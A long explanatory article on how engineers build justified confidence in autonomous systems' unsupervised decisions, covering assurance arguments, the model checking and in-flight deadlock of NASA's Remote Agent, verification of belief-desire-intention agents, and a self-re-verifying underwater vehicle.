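# Justified Confidence in the Unsupervised Decisions of Autonomous Systems Under Unpredictable Conditions

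## What justified confidence in an unsupervised decision means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals in a changing environment and chooses its own actions with little or no human help. Driverless cars are a familiar example, but other autonomous systems fly, work under water or exist only as software. Many of their choices are unsupervised decisions, which take effect without a human approving them or being able to correct them in time. People who build, license or live alongside these systems therefore need reasons in advance to expect that the decisions will be acceptable. Those reasons are hardest to give for a novel situation, which is a condition that the designers did not foresee and that is missing from the system's specification, models, tests or training data.

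*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot that parks customers' cars. Someone might ask whether the robot will notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath, and what it will do if it does. They might also ask how it will react to a person who chases it, yelling, or blocks its way. Once somebody has asked such a question, the developers can fit a sensor and write a test. Harel and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the developers must also convince a wide public that the robot will act acceptably in conditions nobody has yet described. Answering more questions provides no evidence about the ones nobody has asked.

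### Autonomy and automation

Harel and colleagues define autonomous behaviour by five functions that a system carries out with little or no intervention from people or other systems. Perception takes in stimuli and resolves their ambiguities. In the parking robot, it would turn camera and heat readings into the information that an animal is lying under a car. Reflection builds and constantly updates a model of the surroundings, which now includes the animal's position. Goal management chooses the goals that matter in the current state, so avoiding harm to the animal takes priority over parking quickly. Planning computes a sequence of actions that meets those goals. Self-adaptation adjusts the goals and decision processes over time through learning and reasoning. For example, a robot that kept finding cats under warm engines might begin to look there first.

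*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) introduced the scheme by comparing a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a soccer robot and a self-driving car. The thermostat switches a heater on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. Sifakis classes it as automated but not autonomous because its goals never change, its stimuli need no interpretation, and it can observe and control everything relevant to its task. The self-driving car has to deal with an unpredictably changing number of other agents, under traffic rules that change and are hard to state formally.

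In 2018 Sifakis required an autonomous agent to use at least one of the five functions, whereas the 2019 definition lists all five. Read strictly, the later definition would exclude a driving system that never learns on the road. Practitioners interviewed for *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) also disagreed on this point. Some held that a system must evolve by itself, while others would accept a rule-based system that handles its tasks intelligently. It is easier to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, as Sifakis also does, and to ask how much of each function the machine performs and how much a human still does.

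*Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) distinguishes automation, which follows fixed rules, from autonomy, for which nobody can write explicit rules covering every goal and situation. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a welding robot that corrects its own movements by feedback but works in a factory that engineers have arranged around it to account for likely variations. The same machine in a street would need a different kind of assurance. Gammelli and colleagues write that cars, drones and walking robots "inevitably encounter novel situations". Better engineering does not remove this novelty, because people build autonomous systems for places where they cannot write all the rules beforehand.

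A system's plan can cause harm if its model of the environment is incomplete. Sifakis describes a planner that works on a graph whose nodes are states of the environment. The system triggers some transitions between states, but it cannot control others, such as a pedestrian stepping out. To avoid a harmful state and reach a target, the planner looks for a part of the graph that excludes the harmful state, that no uncontrollable transition leaves, and in which the system's own actions can lead to the target. A plan inside that part is safe, provided that the graph contains everything the environment can do. The graph is an environment model, a description of the outside world on which a proof, a simulation or the system itself relies. If the dog can bolt from under the car and the graph has no such transition, the planner may return a plan that is safe in the model but injures the dog. The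 guarantee is weaker for a large or infinite environment, where the system uses rules of thumb to plan a limited number of steps ahead and no theory guarantees that a suitable plan exists.

### Grounds for confidence

Justified confidence is the belief that a system will behave acceptably, held no more strongly than the evidence and argument for it warrant. Rushby (2017) notes in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* that confidence is a psychological state. It is rational only if reasons support it, but people can come to trust a system without such reasons, for example because a robot moves smoothly and yields politely. Harel and colleagues want future systems to look safe as well as be safe, so that people feel at ease with them, but a system can look safe without being safe. The term also appears in policy. In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* (2021), the US National Security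 Commission on Artificial Intelligence made such confidence a condition for developing and fielding AI.

Rushby breaks the belief into four claims:

- The requirements satisfy the customer's intent.
- The assumptions correctly describe the world.
- The specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
- The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

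Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Rushby's usage also includes the step from requirements to specification. Validation means showing that the system does what its users and the public need, whether or not anyone wrote that down, and it includes checking the assumptions against the world. Suppose the makers of the parking robot prove that it stops for every obstacle taller than 30 centimetres. If a sleeping dog is lower than that, the proof is still correct, but the robot is unacceptable. Harel and colleagues add that some needs go unstated until users see a prototype that fails to meet them.

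*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by an IEEE working group (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), describes verification as the process that establishes justified confidence. On Rushby's account, verification supplies only part of that confidence. The rest depends on whether the assumptions behind a proof fit the world, and this is the part in doubt in novel situations.

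Rushby also puts the belief into numbers. Let p_nf be the probability, as an assessor judges it, that a system has no faults, meaning that all four claims hold. Let p_F|f be the probability that a faulty system fails on a given occasion of use. A fault-free system by definition never fails, so the probability of failure per use is

p_F|f × (1 − p_nf).

Regulators of early nuclear protection systems seem to have presumed a fault, which sets p_nf to 0, and therefore required enough random testing to show that p_F|f was below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted a p_nf of 0.9 based on other evidence, tests showing a p_F|f below 1 in 100 would have supported the same bound on the overall probability of failure. A wrong assumption about the world counts as a fault here, so examining the code alone cannot justify a high p_nf.

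A reason can also be bad even when the belief it supports is true. Rushby borrows Bertrand Russell's case of a woman who looks at a clock at two o'clock and correctly reads the time, unaware that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The possibility that the clock has stopped is a defeater, a doubt or counter-example that would undermine a step in an argument. Tests of autonomous systems have the same weakness. Harel and colleagues imagine a factory delivery vehicle facing two posts that are only slightly farther apart than its width. The vehicle drives between them and the observer records a success, but the vehicle may have misclassified one of the posts. Unless the testers also inspect what the vehicle perceived, they can't tell whether it drove through for the right reason.

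Rushby's remedy is to search for defeaters until no one can imagine new evidence that would change the verdict. He sets this standard for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. He admits that it presupposes a predictable system in a predictable world. Aviation comes close because it accepts extra work to keep its systems predictable. An airliner may use as many as 30 separately certified control laws instead of one that adapts itself to speed and altitude. Rushby considers the same level of assurance unlikely for autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings and suggests "at least as good as a human" as a plausible goal. For these systems, he would keep the search for defeaters just as thorough but accept weaker evidence on individual points. However, a search limited by what people can imagine can miss precisely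 the unpredictable situations at issue.

### Not knowing what could occur

Some uncertainty is about the value of a known quantity. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of a car whose mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the exact diameter of the wheels, which a car needs for measuring its speed and can estimate more accurately as it drives. Engineers can put bounds on such quantities and plan for the worst value within them. Not knowing what could occur is a different kind of uncertainty. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls it ontological uncertainty, meaning complete ignorance in the model of some relevant aspect of the system. It offers the rule of thumb that uncertainty about a quantity concerns the model's accuracy, while ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. For example,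 a parking robot has a problem of accuracy if it is unsure where a dog is lying, but its model is incorrect if its designers never considered that animals lie under cars. More precise estimates of the quantities already in the model would not fix that omission.

Harel and colleagues trace unpredictability to limited control over the environment, the emergence of new objects and events, and the explosive growth in the number of ways conditions combine. Leahy and colleagues add environments that change over time and systems that change their own environment. Together these suggest four kinds of novel situation.

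- A new combination of familiar things. A driverless car may be able to cope with a poorly marked diversion, with a police officer's hand signals, and with a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop, and still have no record of all three at once. Twenty conditions that are each simply present or absent already yield more than a million combinations.
- A new kind of object or event. Sifakis's design gives the system a list, drawn up at design time, of all relevant types of agents and objects. A type of vehicle that reaches the market afterwards is not on it.
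- A world that has changed since design. A city rewrites its traffic rules, and a car that recognises every object in the street now predicts the other drivers wrongly. Moving a system to a setting for which nobody designed it has much the same effect.
- An effect of the system's own presence. A delivery vehicle that repeats its path with unusual precision wears out the grass. People may also take liberties with robots that they would not take with human drivers.

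Each kind of unpredictable condition limits the evidence in a different way. Testers can sample some combinations of the things on their list, though never all of them, but these tests cannot include an object missing from the list. Data collected before deployment become outdated when the world changes, and they cannot include people's reactions to a machine that was not yet there.

Engineers have several ways to limit the damage. They can define an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which they design a system to work, and keep the system within it. They can measure coverage, the share of relevant situations that a set of tests has explored, although this requires a description of the full range of those situations. They can add a run-time monitor, a component that checks the system as it runs and signals when a required condition or an assumption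 no longer holds. They can also provide a fallback, a simpler behaviour that the system switches to when they can no longer rely on its normal behaviour. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid the more hazardous roads or stop altogether. Someone also has to choose the fallback and verify it.

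### The claim of 2019

In the related-work section of a preprint, Harel and colleagues listed autonomic computing (computer systems that manage themselves), research on multi-agent systems, self-aware and symbiotic computing, and the conferences and journals on autonomy. They wrote that in this work "it is still hard to find theories and tools" for building confidence, or trust, in a system's "totally-unsupervised decision making" when it faces unpredictable conditions and events.

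They conceded that existing tests do pursue coverage of the system's possible actions, its lines of code, and the "already known and already predicted" conditions in the environment. They cited DeepTest, which varies known conditions to uncover undesired behaviour in neural networks. They mentioned the miles that car makers report, but asked for enough additional information for an outsider to confirm that the chance of a vehicle anywhere meeting an untested scenario and mishandling it is small enough. They also accepted that insurance, legal liability or continued human responsibility might allow such systems to be used without a technical breakthrough.

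So the claim is narrower than it sounds in isolation. It concerns decisions made without human supervision in conditions that nobody predicted, and "hard to find" is weaker than "absent". The support for it is also thin, since it comes from a brief review with no systematic search. In the peer-reviewed version, *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) moved the sentence into their argument for a new engineering foundation and revised it. They now wrote that the literature offered "precious little in way of theories and tools" for confidence in a system's run-time behaviour in unpredictable situations. They no longer mentioned a total lack of supervision, which widens the claim. They also explained that they had in mind systems that would become prevalent only a good number of years later.

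A fair test of the claim has to examine, for each particular system, what the developers or testers showed, which assumptions that result depends on, and what happens when one of those assumptions fails. Suppose the maker of the parking robot reports 500 trials in which the robot stopped every time for a dog under a car. The trials show that it stopped for those dogs, in those positions. Anyone who applies the result to a busy garage in August assumes that other animals resemble the dogs, that the heat sensor works as well in summer as it did in the trials, and that the robot stopped because it had recognised an animal. If an animal is no warmer than the concrete around it, the robot may stop anyway, call for a human, or drive on without any sign of trouble, and the garage's customers can't tell from the 500 successes which it will do.

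## NASA's Remote Agent and the checking of software agents

In May 1999 NASA put an artificial-intelligence program called the Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe testing twelve new technologies on its way to an asteroid. Operators normally write a timed sequence of commands for a spacecraft and check it before they send it. The Remote Agent instead received goals and worked out the commands on board. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) mention a perceived risk that the program could put together new, untested sequences in response to unexpected situations. Engineers monitored it around the clock and could shut it off with a single command, but they could not communicate with the probe while it photographed asteroids, so its decisions during those periods were unsupervised.

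### The Remote Agent and its ground tests

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main parts in detail. The planner turned goals into tasks. For example, when given the goal of an hour's navigation work each day, it used its model of the spacecraft to work out that it needed photographs of asteroids, queried the navigation software for which ones, and scheduled a turn to point the camera. The executive broke each task into commands, sent them one at a time and checked their effects. The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It tracked the commands and sensor readings and searched for a combination of component states consistent with both, such as one valve stuck and everything else working. If the executive could not repair a plan, it put the probe into a safe state and requested a new plan.

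*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, lists four faults that engineers simulated in flight: a camera stuck on, a failed electronics unit, a failed sensor and a thruster stuck off. The Remote Agent handled all four. For the camera fault, it made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep using. The faults looked real to the software, but the engineers had chosen them in advance, so the results are evidence only of how it handles failures that people had foreseen.

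Ground tests covered more situations, though unevenly. The most realistic testbeds ran no faster than real time, and the team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of them, so engineers ran most tests on less realistic simulators. For the planner, they listed the quantities that define a scenario and generated tests so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. This found most of the planner's reported bugs, but it could not reliably find failures that depended on three quantities at once. Nayak and colleagues describe one such failure, which arose from a particular relation between the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation session and the length of a turn. The tests also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

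Late in the project the team tried another method, using their knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 moments when the form of the plan would change, and running 88 tests at, near and between those moments. They found two more bugs and estimated that for about 0.5% of possible starting times, the planner would fail to find a plan in time. That estimate applied to one two-day scenario, which they had designed to avoid combinations they knew were harmful.

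### Checking every reachable state

A model checker examines every possible behaviour of a simplified version of a program, whereas tests sample only some of the program's behaviour. A state consists of the value of every variable and the point that each process has reached. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible next step, including each choice of which process moves next, until it finds no new states. If a state or sequence of states violates a specified requirement, the checker prints the steps that led there.

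The obstacle to checking software agents is state explosion. Ten processes that can each be at any of ten points have ten billion combinations of positions, and every added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Engineers therefore leave out detail until the model is small enough to check.

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of Remote Agent's executive with SPIN, a model checker that grew out of early tools for verifying communication protocols (Holzmann 1997). Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks. SPIN then explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in each version of the model, in at most 20 seconds.

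The part they checked prevented tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on would lock that condition in a table, so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background process called a daemon compared the table with a database of the probe's actual condition. The group stated two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. They wrote the second as

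□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed),

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at that moment or some later one".

SPIN found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one merely made the program do some work twice. One of the serious errors was in the daemon, and it needed an unlucky order of events:

1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no inconsistency.
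2. It looks at a counter of events, sees that nothing new has happened, and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a locked condition fails. The signal that should wake the daemon raises the counter, but the daemon has already looked.
4. The daemon goes to sleep and misses the failure.

The group suggested putting the second and fourth steps inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors. The check did not show that the rest of the executive was correct. It also did not rule out more errors in the modelled part, because the group had simplified the code without proving that the simplifications preserved its errors.

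### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday 17 May 1999. It should have ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting by about seven o'clock the next morning, but it did not. The program's executive had stopped working, although its other parts and the probe were healthy. The team collected what information they could and ended the run, with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met.

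Two concurrent threads of the executive deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. One thread had checked for new events and found none, and an event had then arrived just before the thread went to sleep. Havelund and colleagues call the error "isomorphic" to the one in the daemon. The 1997 check could not have caught it, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. The group had also set out to evaluate the technique, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive.

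Engineers had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug, according to JPL. But those tests did not control the order in which the scheduler ran the threads, which can change with whatever else the computer is doing. The tests had included both threads and the event involved in the deadlock, but never with the timing that caused it.

The Ames group then asked whether model checking could have found the fault. On the Friday, some of them read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who received no hint about the suspected error, modelled those lines in Java. They used Java PathFinder, which the group had developed after 1997 to translate Java into SPIN's language, and by Sunday morning it had reported the deadlock. The exercise was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive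 process, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The result is therefore good evidence that a checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would have found this fault in the complete program.

The group also had to simplify the program's event counter, which rises without limit and would have given the model infinitely many states. They made it count 0, 1, 2 and start again, so three new events would leave it unchanged, as if none had occurred. They later built a tool that replaces the counter with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the remembered count equals the current one, and uses automated logic to ensure the simpler program still covers the original's behaviour.

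Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, described another failed assumption in an interview on the podcast CoRecursive. He recalled a formal proof that programs in the language could not deadlock if programmers used only its own constructs. One programmer had called a lower-level Lisp function because he could not otherwise get the effect he needed, and Garret blamed himself for not making the rule clear. He admitted that his memory was hazy. He also recalled that the team had freed the stuck program and continued the same run, whereas Nayak and colleagues wrote in 1999 that they had stopped the run and designed a new one. If Garret is right about the proof, it depended on programmers following the rule, and nobody had checked that they did.

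The team wrote a correction within a day, but the mission's managers refused to send it to the probe because it had not been tested enough. Before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes because each would alter a program that had passed its tests. The managers judged a second deadlock very unlikely during a six-hour run, partly because it had not occurred on the ground. Ground testing had not exposed the problem before the first deadlock either, but this time the team prepared a procedure in case it happened again.

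The six-hour run on Friday met the remaining objectives but produced a different error. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so the agent's record no longer matched the engine's actual state, though this did no harm. The agent stopped the start-up sequence, which Nayak and colleagues call the correct response to the missing confirmation. Bernard and colleagues add that the team had known the program was vulnerable to lost messages but had judged a fix to be outside the scope of the experiment.

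A tool for one kind of unpredictable condition existed two decades before Harel and colleagues complained that such tools were lacking. A model checker can find a fatal order of events that nobody has imagined, as long as someone has put the relevant code and events into the model. However, *Model Checking for Formal Verification of Space Systems* points out that a model checker cannot test the finished system in its working environment. Checking the executive's threads also would not have corrected the false record of the engine.

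### Proving why an agent chooses

Later research on software agents separated whether an agent's information is true from whether its choices are right given that information. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) concentrate on the choices. They use the belief-desire-intention design. An agent's beliefs are its stored information about itself, other agents and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. A programmer supplies plans that connect them. In one example, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food, so it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats.

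This design puts the important choices in one component and leaves continuous control, such as holding an aircraft on course, to others. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that modelling decisions and continuous motion together scales poorly as the decisions become more complex. Separating them lets engineers check the deciding agent on its own and then combine the result with an analysis of the motion. The agent usually receives yes-or-no signals, such as whether a temperature has passed a threshold, so it has far fewer possible states than the physical system.

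Fisher and colleagues check the agent with an extension of a later version of Java PathFinder, which runs the agent's actual program and so doesn't need a separate model of it. They first list every signal the program can receive from outside. The checker then explores all combinations of those signals, without assuming which are likely or even physically possible. They call this an unrestricted environment.

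The parking robot can serve as a small example. Suppose its makers want to prove that if it believes an obstacle is ahead, it never chooses to proceed:

□(B obstacle → ¬A proceed).

Here B means "the agent believes" and A means "the agent issues the command". In each cycle, the robot updates its belief from the sensor and then issues one command. When it believes the way is clear, it adopts an intention consisting of three "proceed" commands.

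In every cycle the checker follows one branch in which the sensor reports an obstacle and another in which it does not. It soon finds a violation. In the first cycle the way is clear, and the robot adopts the intention and moves. In the second, the sensor reports an obstacle and the robot updates its belief, but it still issues the next "proceed" command, which is already on its list. The programmer corrects this by making the robot consult its belief before each command and wait if it believes there is an obstacle. Only eight combinations now matter, because the belief has two values and the number of remaining commands runs from zero to three. In the four combinations with a believed obstacle the robot waits, so the property holds for every possible sequence of sensor reports. This result depends on the belief staying fixed from when the robot consults it until it issues the command. If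 the belief could change in that interval, the robot would have the same kind of gap as the Remote Agent's executive.

Now put a sleeping dog in front of the robot, too low for the sensor to detect. The robot has no belief that an obstacle is ahead, so it proceeds and injures the dog. The property still holds, because it forbids proceeding only when the belief is present. To prove something about the dog, the makers need a second premise:

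□(obstacle → B obstacle).

Together, the two properties imply □(obstacle → ¬A proceed), meaning that the robot never proceeds when there really is an obstacle. But the second property depends on the robot's sensors and on things in its surroundings, such as dogs, so examining the agent's program cannot establish it. Even a robot with no obstacle sensor would satisfy the first property.

Fisher and colleagues accept this limit and defend the method on two grounds. First, nobody can build an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will bring about there. Second, we already judge people in a similar way, calling their behaviour safe if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see. The general requirement is that an agent never intends a course of action that it believes will eventually lead to something bad. Its makers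 can then distinguish an agent that caused harm through a false belief from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. Authorities certifying an aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe, but with a software agent they could inspect the choices directly.

That distinction helps assign blame and repair the program, but the dog's owner can't use it to predict how often the robot will be wrong. The checks do find faults. The researchers proved that whenever a simulated satellite believed it was off its path, it would eventually intend to return. They could not prove that it would always stay on the path, since a broken fuel line might push it off. They also failed to prove that it would always get back, and the attempt exposed several bugs. In one, a request to change position arrived during a repair, and the satellite tried to move to two places at once. They also checked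 an agent for unmanned aircraft against three rules from British aviation law, including the rule that an aircraft approaching another head-on turns right.

The "unrestricted" environment is also limited to the signals on the list. The checker covers every combination of these signals, including ones no engineer has thought of, but it never considers an object for which the program has no signal. The paper does not cover agents that learn or make new plans, and it names probability as the most important extension. Other researchers have since had an underwater vehicle repeat probabilistic checks as it operates, and Sifakis included properties of agents' knowledge and norms in a framework he published in 2026.

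### Trust learned from other agents

An agent can sometimes correct a false belief by asking other agents, but then it has to decide which of them to trust. In research on multi-agent systems, trust often means an estimate of how another agent will behave, based on its record. That record may come from direct dealings with the other agent or from the reports of others, and researchers use the term reputation for the second kind.

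A common way to calculate it assumes that every interaction has the same unknown probability p of turning out well. If all values of p are equally plausible at first, then after g good and b bad outcomes p follows a Beta distribution with parameters g + 1 and b + 1, whose mean is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). Suppose a delivery robot relies on another robot to report whether a corridor is clear, and 8 of 10 reports have been right. The distribution is then Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. With so few reports the estimate is uncertain, and p has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.48 and 0.94. After 80 right reports out of 100, the mean would be 0.79 and the range much narrower.

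The calculation assumes that the next report resembles the earlier ones. Suppose that the 8 correct reports came by day and the 2 wrong ones at night. The daytime record alone gives a mean of 0.9 and the night record 0.25, so the overall 0.75 describes neither condition. If the corridor then fills with smoke for the first time, the probability of a correct report in smoke is a separate quantity with no observations. Its distribution is still Beta(1, 1), the initial assumption that all values are equally plausible, with a mean of 0.5. A thousand more reports in clear air would leave it unchanged. To apply the record to smoke, someone has to argue that whatever makes the robot reliable in clear air also works in smoke, and the record contains no evidence for that.

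The Remote Agent's ground tests had the same weakness. If we count 3,000 successful runs and no failures, the formula gives a 1 in 3,002 probability that the next run will fail. But the Remote Agent then ran in space, on a computer whose threads ran with different timing than in the tests.

More recent work bases trust on how well an agent can perceive the current situation, so it can apply even to agents that have never met. Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, consider four driverless vehicles at an intersection with a pedestrian. Each vehicle tells the others whether it believes a pedestrian is present. One vehicle counts as more expert than another if it is at least as good on every measured attribute, such as distance and viewing angle, and better on at least one. If one vehicle is closer and the other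 has the better angle, neither counts as more expert.

The researchers compare several ways of combining the beliefs. The vehicles can follow the majority or the single most expert vehicle, or each can consult a fixed number of vehicles that outrank it and abandon its own belief only if they all disagree with it. Saidi and colleagues argue that majority voting does not necessarily make the beliefs more reliable and requires a lot of communication. They also report that collaboration does not always help, and that the result depends heavily on the quality of the group and the rule for combining beliefs.

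Their ranking does not need a long record, but it assumes that the measured attributes are the ones that matter at that moment. If a parked van hides the pedestrian from the two best-placed vehicles, both experts report that nobody is there. A third vehicle, farther away and at a worse angle, can see her past the end of the van, but it gives up its correct belief because of their reports.

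## A self-adapting underwater vehicle that re-verifies itself

The Remote Agent deadlocked because of code that programmers wrote after the 1997 check of its executive. A system that reconfigures itself in operation faces this problem continually, because its latest configuration may be unchecked. Some researchers have therefore built systems that repeat the check themselves whenever something changes.

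### Autonomic computing

In October 2001, IBM warned in a manifesto that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, configure and tune. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) described the company's proposed solution, systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. These systems would configure themselves, improve their own performance, repair their faults and defend themselves against attack. IBM named the idea after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention.

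Their design attaches a manager program to an ordinary component, such as a server or a database. The manager monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses the information, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge at every step. In one example, an accounting system installs five new modules and, minutes later, detects faulty output in three of them. It returns to the old version, uses its log files to identify the module at fault, and sends a report to a developer. Researchers still organise the field around this loop. The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), for example, sorts recent work by its steps.

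Kephart and Chess expected verification to be difficult because designers of large systems would struggle to anticipate the environment. They thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones, and suggested running a new component alongside a trusted one that does the same job. They warned that self-management would magnify the consequences of any mistake people made in specifying the goals.

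### The vehicle and its requirements

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, added formal verification to the loop and called their method ENTRUST. Their main example is a simulated unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the sea, such as its salinity. Operators cannot stay in contact with such a vehicle during a mission, so it has to deal with a failing sensor by itself. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed, under four requirements:

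- **Throughput.** It should take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- **Energy.** The sensors should use no more than 120 joules per 10 metres.
- **Cost.** If several configurations meet both limits, the vehicle should use the one with the lowest value of w₁E + w₂/s, where E is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres and s is the speed. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of saving energy against that of finishing sooner.
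- **Safety.** If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, the vehicle must stop.

Before the mission, the team modelled the four steps of the controller's loop and used UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time limits, to prove nine general properties, including the absence of deadlock. They also proved that the controller would choose zero speed when the two seconds ran out. Each proof of a general property took at most 12 minutes. On board, a program runs the verified models directly, which avoids the errors people can make when turning a model into code. The team tested that program thoroughly but did not prove it correct.

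The other three requirements depend on the condition of the sensors at the time, so the vehicle has to check them during the mission.

### Checking during the mission

For this the controller uses a Markov model, which consists of states and the probabilities or rates of moving between them. What happens next depends only on the current state. Each sensor's model has states for being on or off, for taking a measurement, and for an accurate or inaccurate result. The engineers fix these states in advance but leave some numbers open. Sensor i takes rᵢ measurements per second, and each is accurate with probability pᵢ, which depends on the vehicle's speed. The expected number of accurate measurements over 10 metres is then roughly

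(10/s) × the sum of rᵢpᵢ over the sensors that are on.

A probabilistic model checker calculates quantities like this from the model. ENTRUST uses one called PRISM. The checkers used on the Remote Agent instead looked for forbidden sequences of events.

In one scenario, the vehicle travels at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements per second. Sensor 3's rate then drops to one measurement per second.

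1. The controller reads the new rate and enters it in the model.
2. PRISM checks 147 configurations, made up of seven combinations of active sensors at 21 speeds each. The controller discards those that violate the throughput or energy requirement and picks the cheapest of the rest, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.
3. The controller plans the order of the changes: sensor 1 on, sensor 3 off, then the new speed.
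4. It carries out the plan.
5. It adds PRISM's results to the safety case.

The team wrote most of that safety case before the mission. It contained the evidence about the controller and the safety requirement, with empty slots for the evidence on throughput, energy and cost. The controller fills these slots after each reconfiguration and stores every version, so an auditor can later see why it chose each configuration.

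Calinescu and colleagues injected sudden drops in the sensors' measurement rates, complete sensor failures and recoveries. In a run of 2,100 simulated seconds, the controller responded correctly to each change. If the vehicle had kept its initial configuration, it would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres while sensor 3 was degraded, 15 while sensor 2 was degraded, and 7 while both were. When both were degraded, the adaptive vehicle used only sensor 1 and slowed to 2.1 metres per second. The team also ran 120 experiments on vehicles with three to six sensors, with random energy use and cost weights. The controller always adopted a configuration that met the requirements if there was one, and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

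Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop. The time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and the team considered this version suitable for at most hundreds of configurations. They obtained similar results for a currency-trading system, whose fallback was to skip the trade. They did not test either system in real-world use.

The team described the injected changes as unexpected. The vehicle's controller had no information about when they would come, but it had been built to receive only one kind of signal, a new measurement rate. People had foreseen these failures, as they had the four faults simulated on Deep Space 1.

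### When a sensor becomes less accurate

A sensor may also keep its measurement rate but become less accurate. The team did not inject this failure, and it is harder to detect because the controller has to estimate accuracy from a sample. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give a more general version of the formula for trust between agents, in which engineers choose the starting estimate and its weight. If the earlier estimate is p₀, with the weight of n₀ observations, and k of n new measurements are accurate, the new estimate is

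(n₀p₀ + k)/(n₀ + n).

Suppose that each sensor is 80% accurate at speeds up to 2.8 metres per second and useless above that. With sensors 2 and 3 on at 2.8 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.57 seconds and can expect 3.57 × 4 × (0.8 + 0.8), or about 22.9, accurate measurements. Sensor 3 then deteriorates, and only 50 of its next 100 measurements are accurate. If the earlier estimate has the weight of 20 observations, the new one is (16 + 50)/120, or 0.55. The expected number falls to 19.3, so the checker rejects the current configuration. Two alternatives, with the team's rates, energy figures and cost weights but without the energy for switching sensors, compare as follows:

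| Configuration | Accurate measurements per 10 m | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 m/s | 19.3 | 64 J | Rejected |
| Sensors 2 and 3 at 2.6 m/s | 20.8 | 69 J | 146 |
| Sensors 1 and 2 at 2.8 m/s | 25.7 | 88 J | 159 |

The controller would therefore keep the faulty sensor on and slow down slightly.

The result depends heavily on the weight of the earlier estimate. If the engineers had given it the weight of 200 observations, the new estimate would be 0.70 and the expected number 21.4. The checker would then accept the current configuration, even though the sensor's actual accuracy of 50% would give only 18.6. If accuracy stayed at 50%, the controller would need more than 400 measurements to reject the configuration. That would take 100 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 280 metres while violating its throughput requirement.

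One remedy is to give old observations less weight. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) does this for a robot that helps people dress. If an observation's weight falls by a factor of 1.05 every second, one that is a minute old counts about 5% as much as a new one. The estimate then follows changes faster but fluctuates more, because it effectively uses fewer observations.

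The controller also needs a way to tell which measurements are accurate. If the same layer of algae distorts all three sensors, their readings will still agree, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

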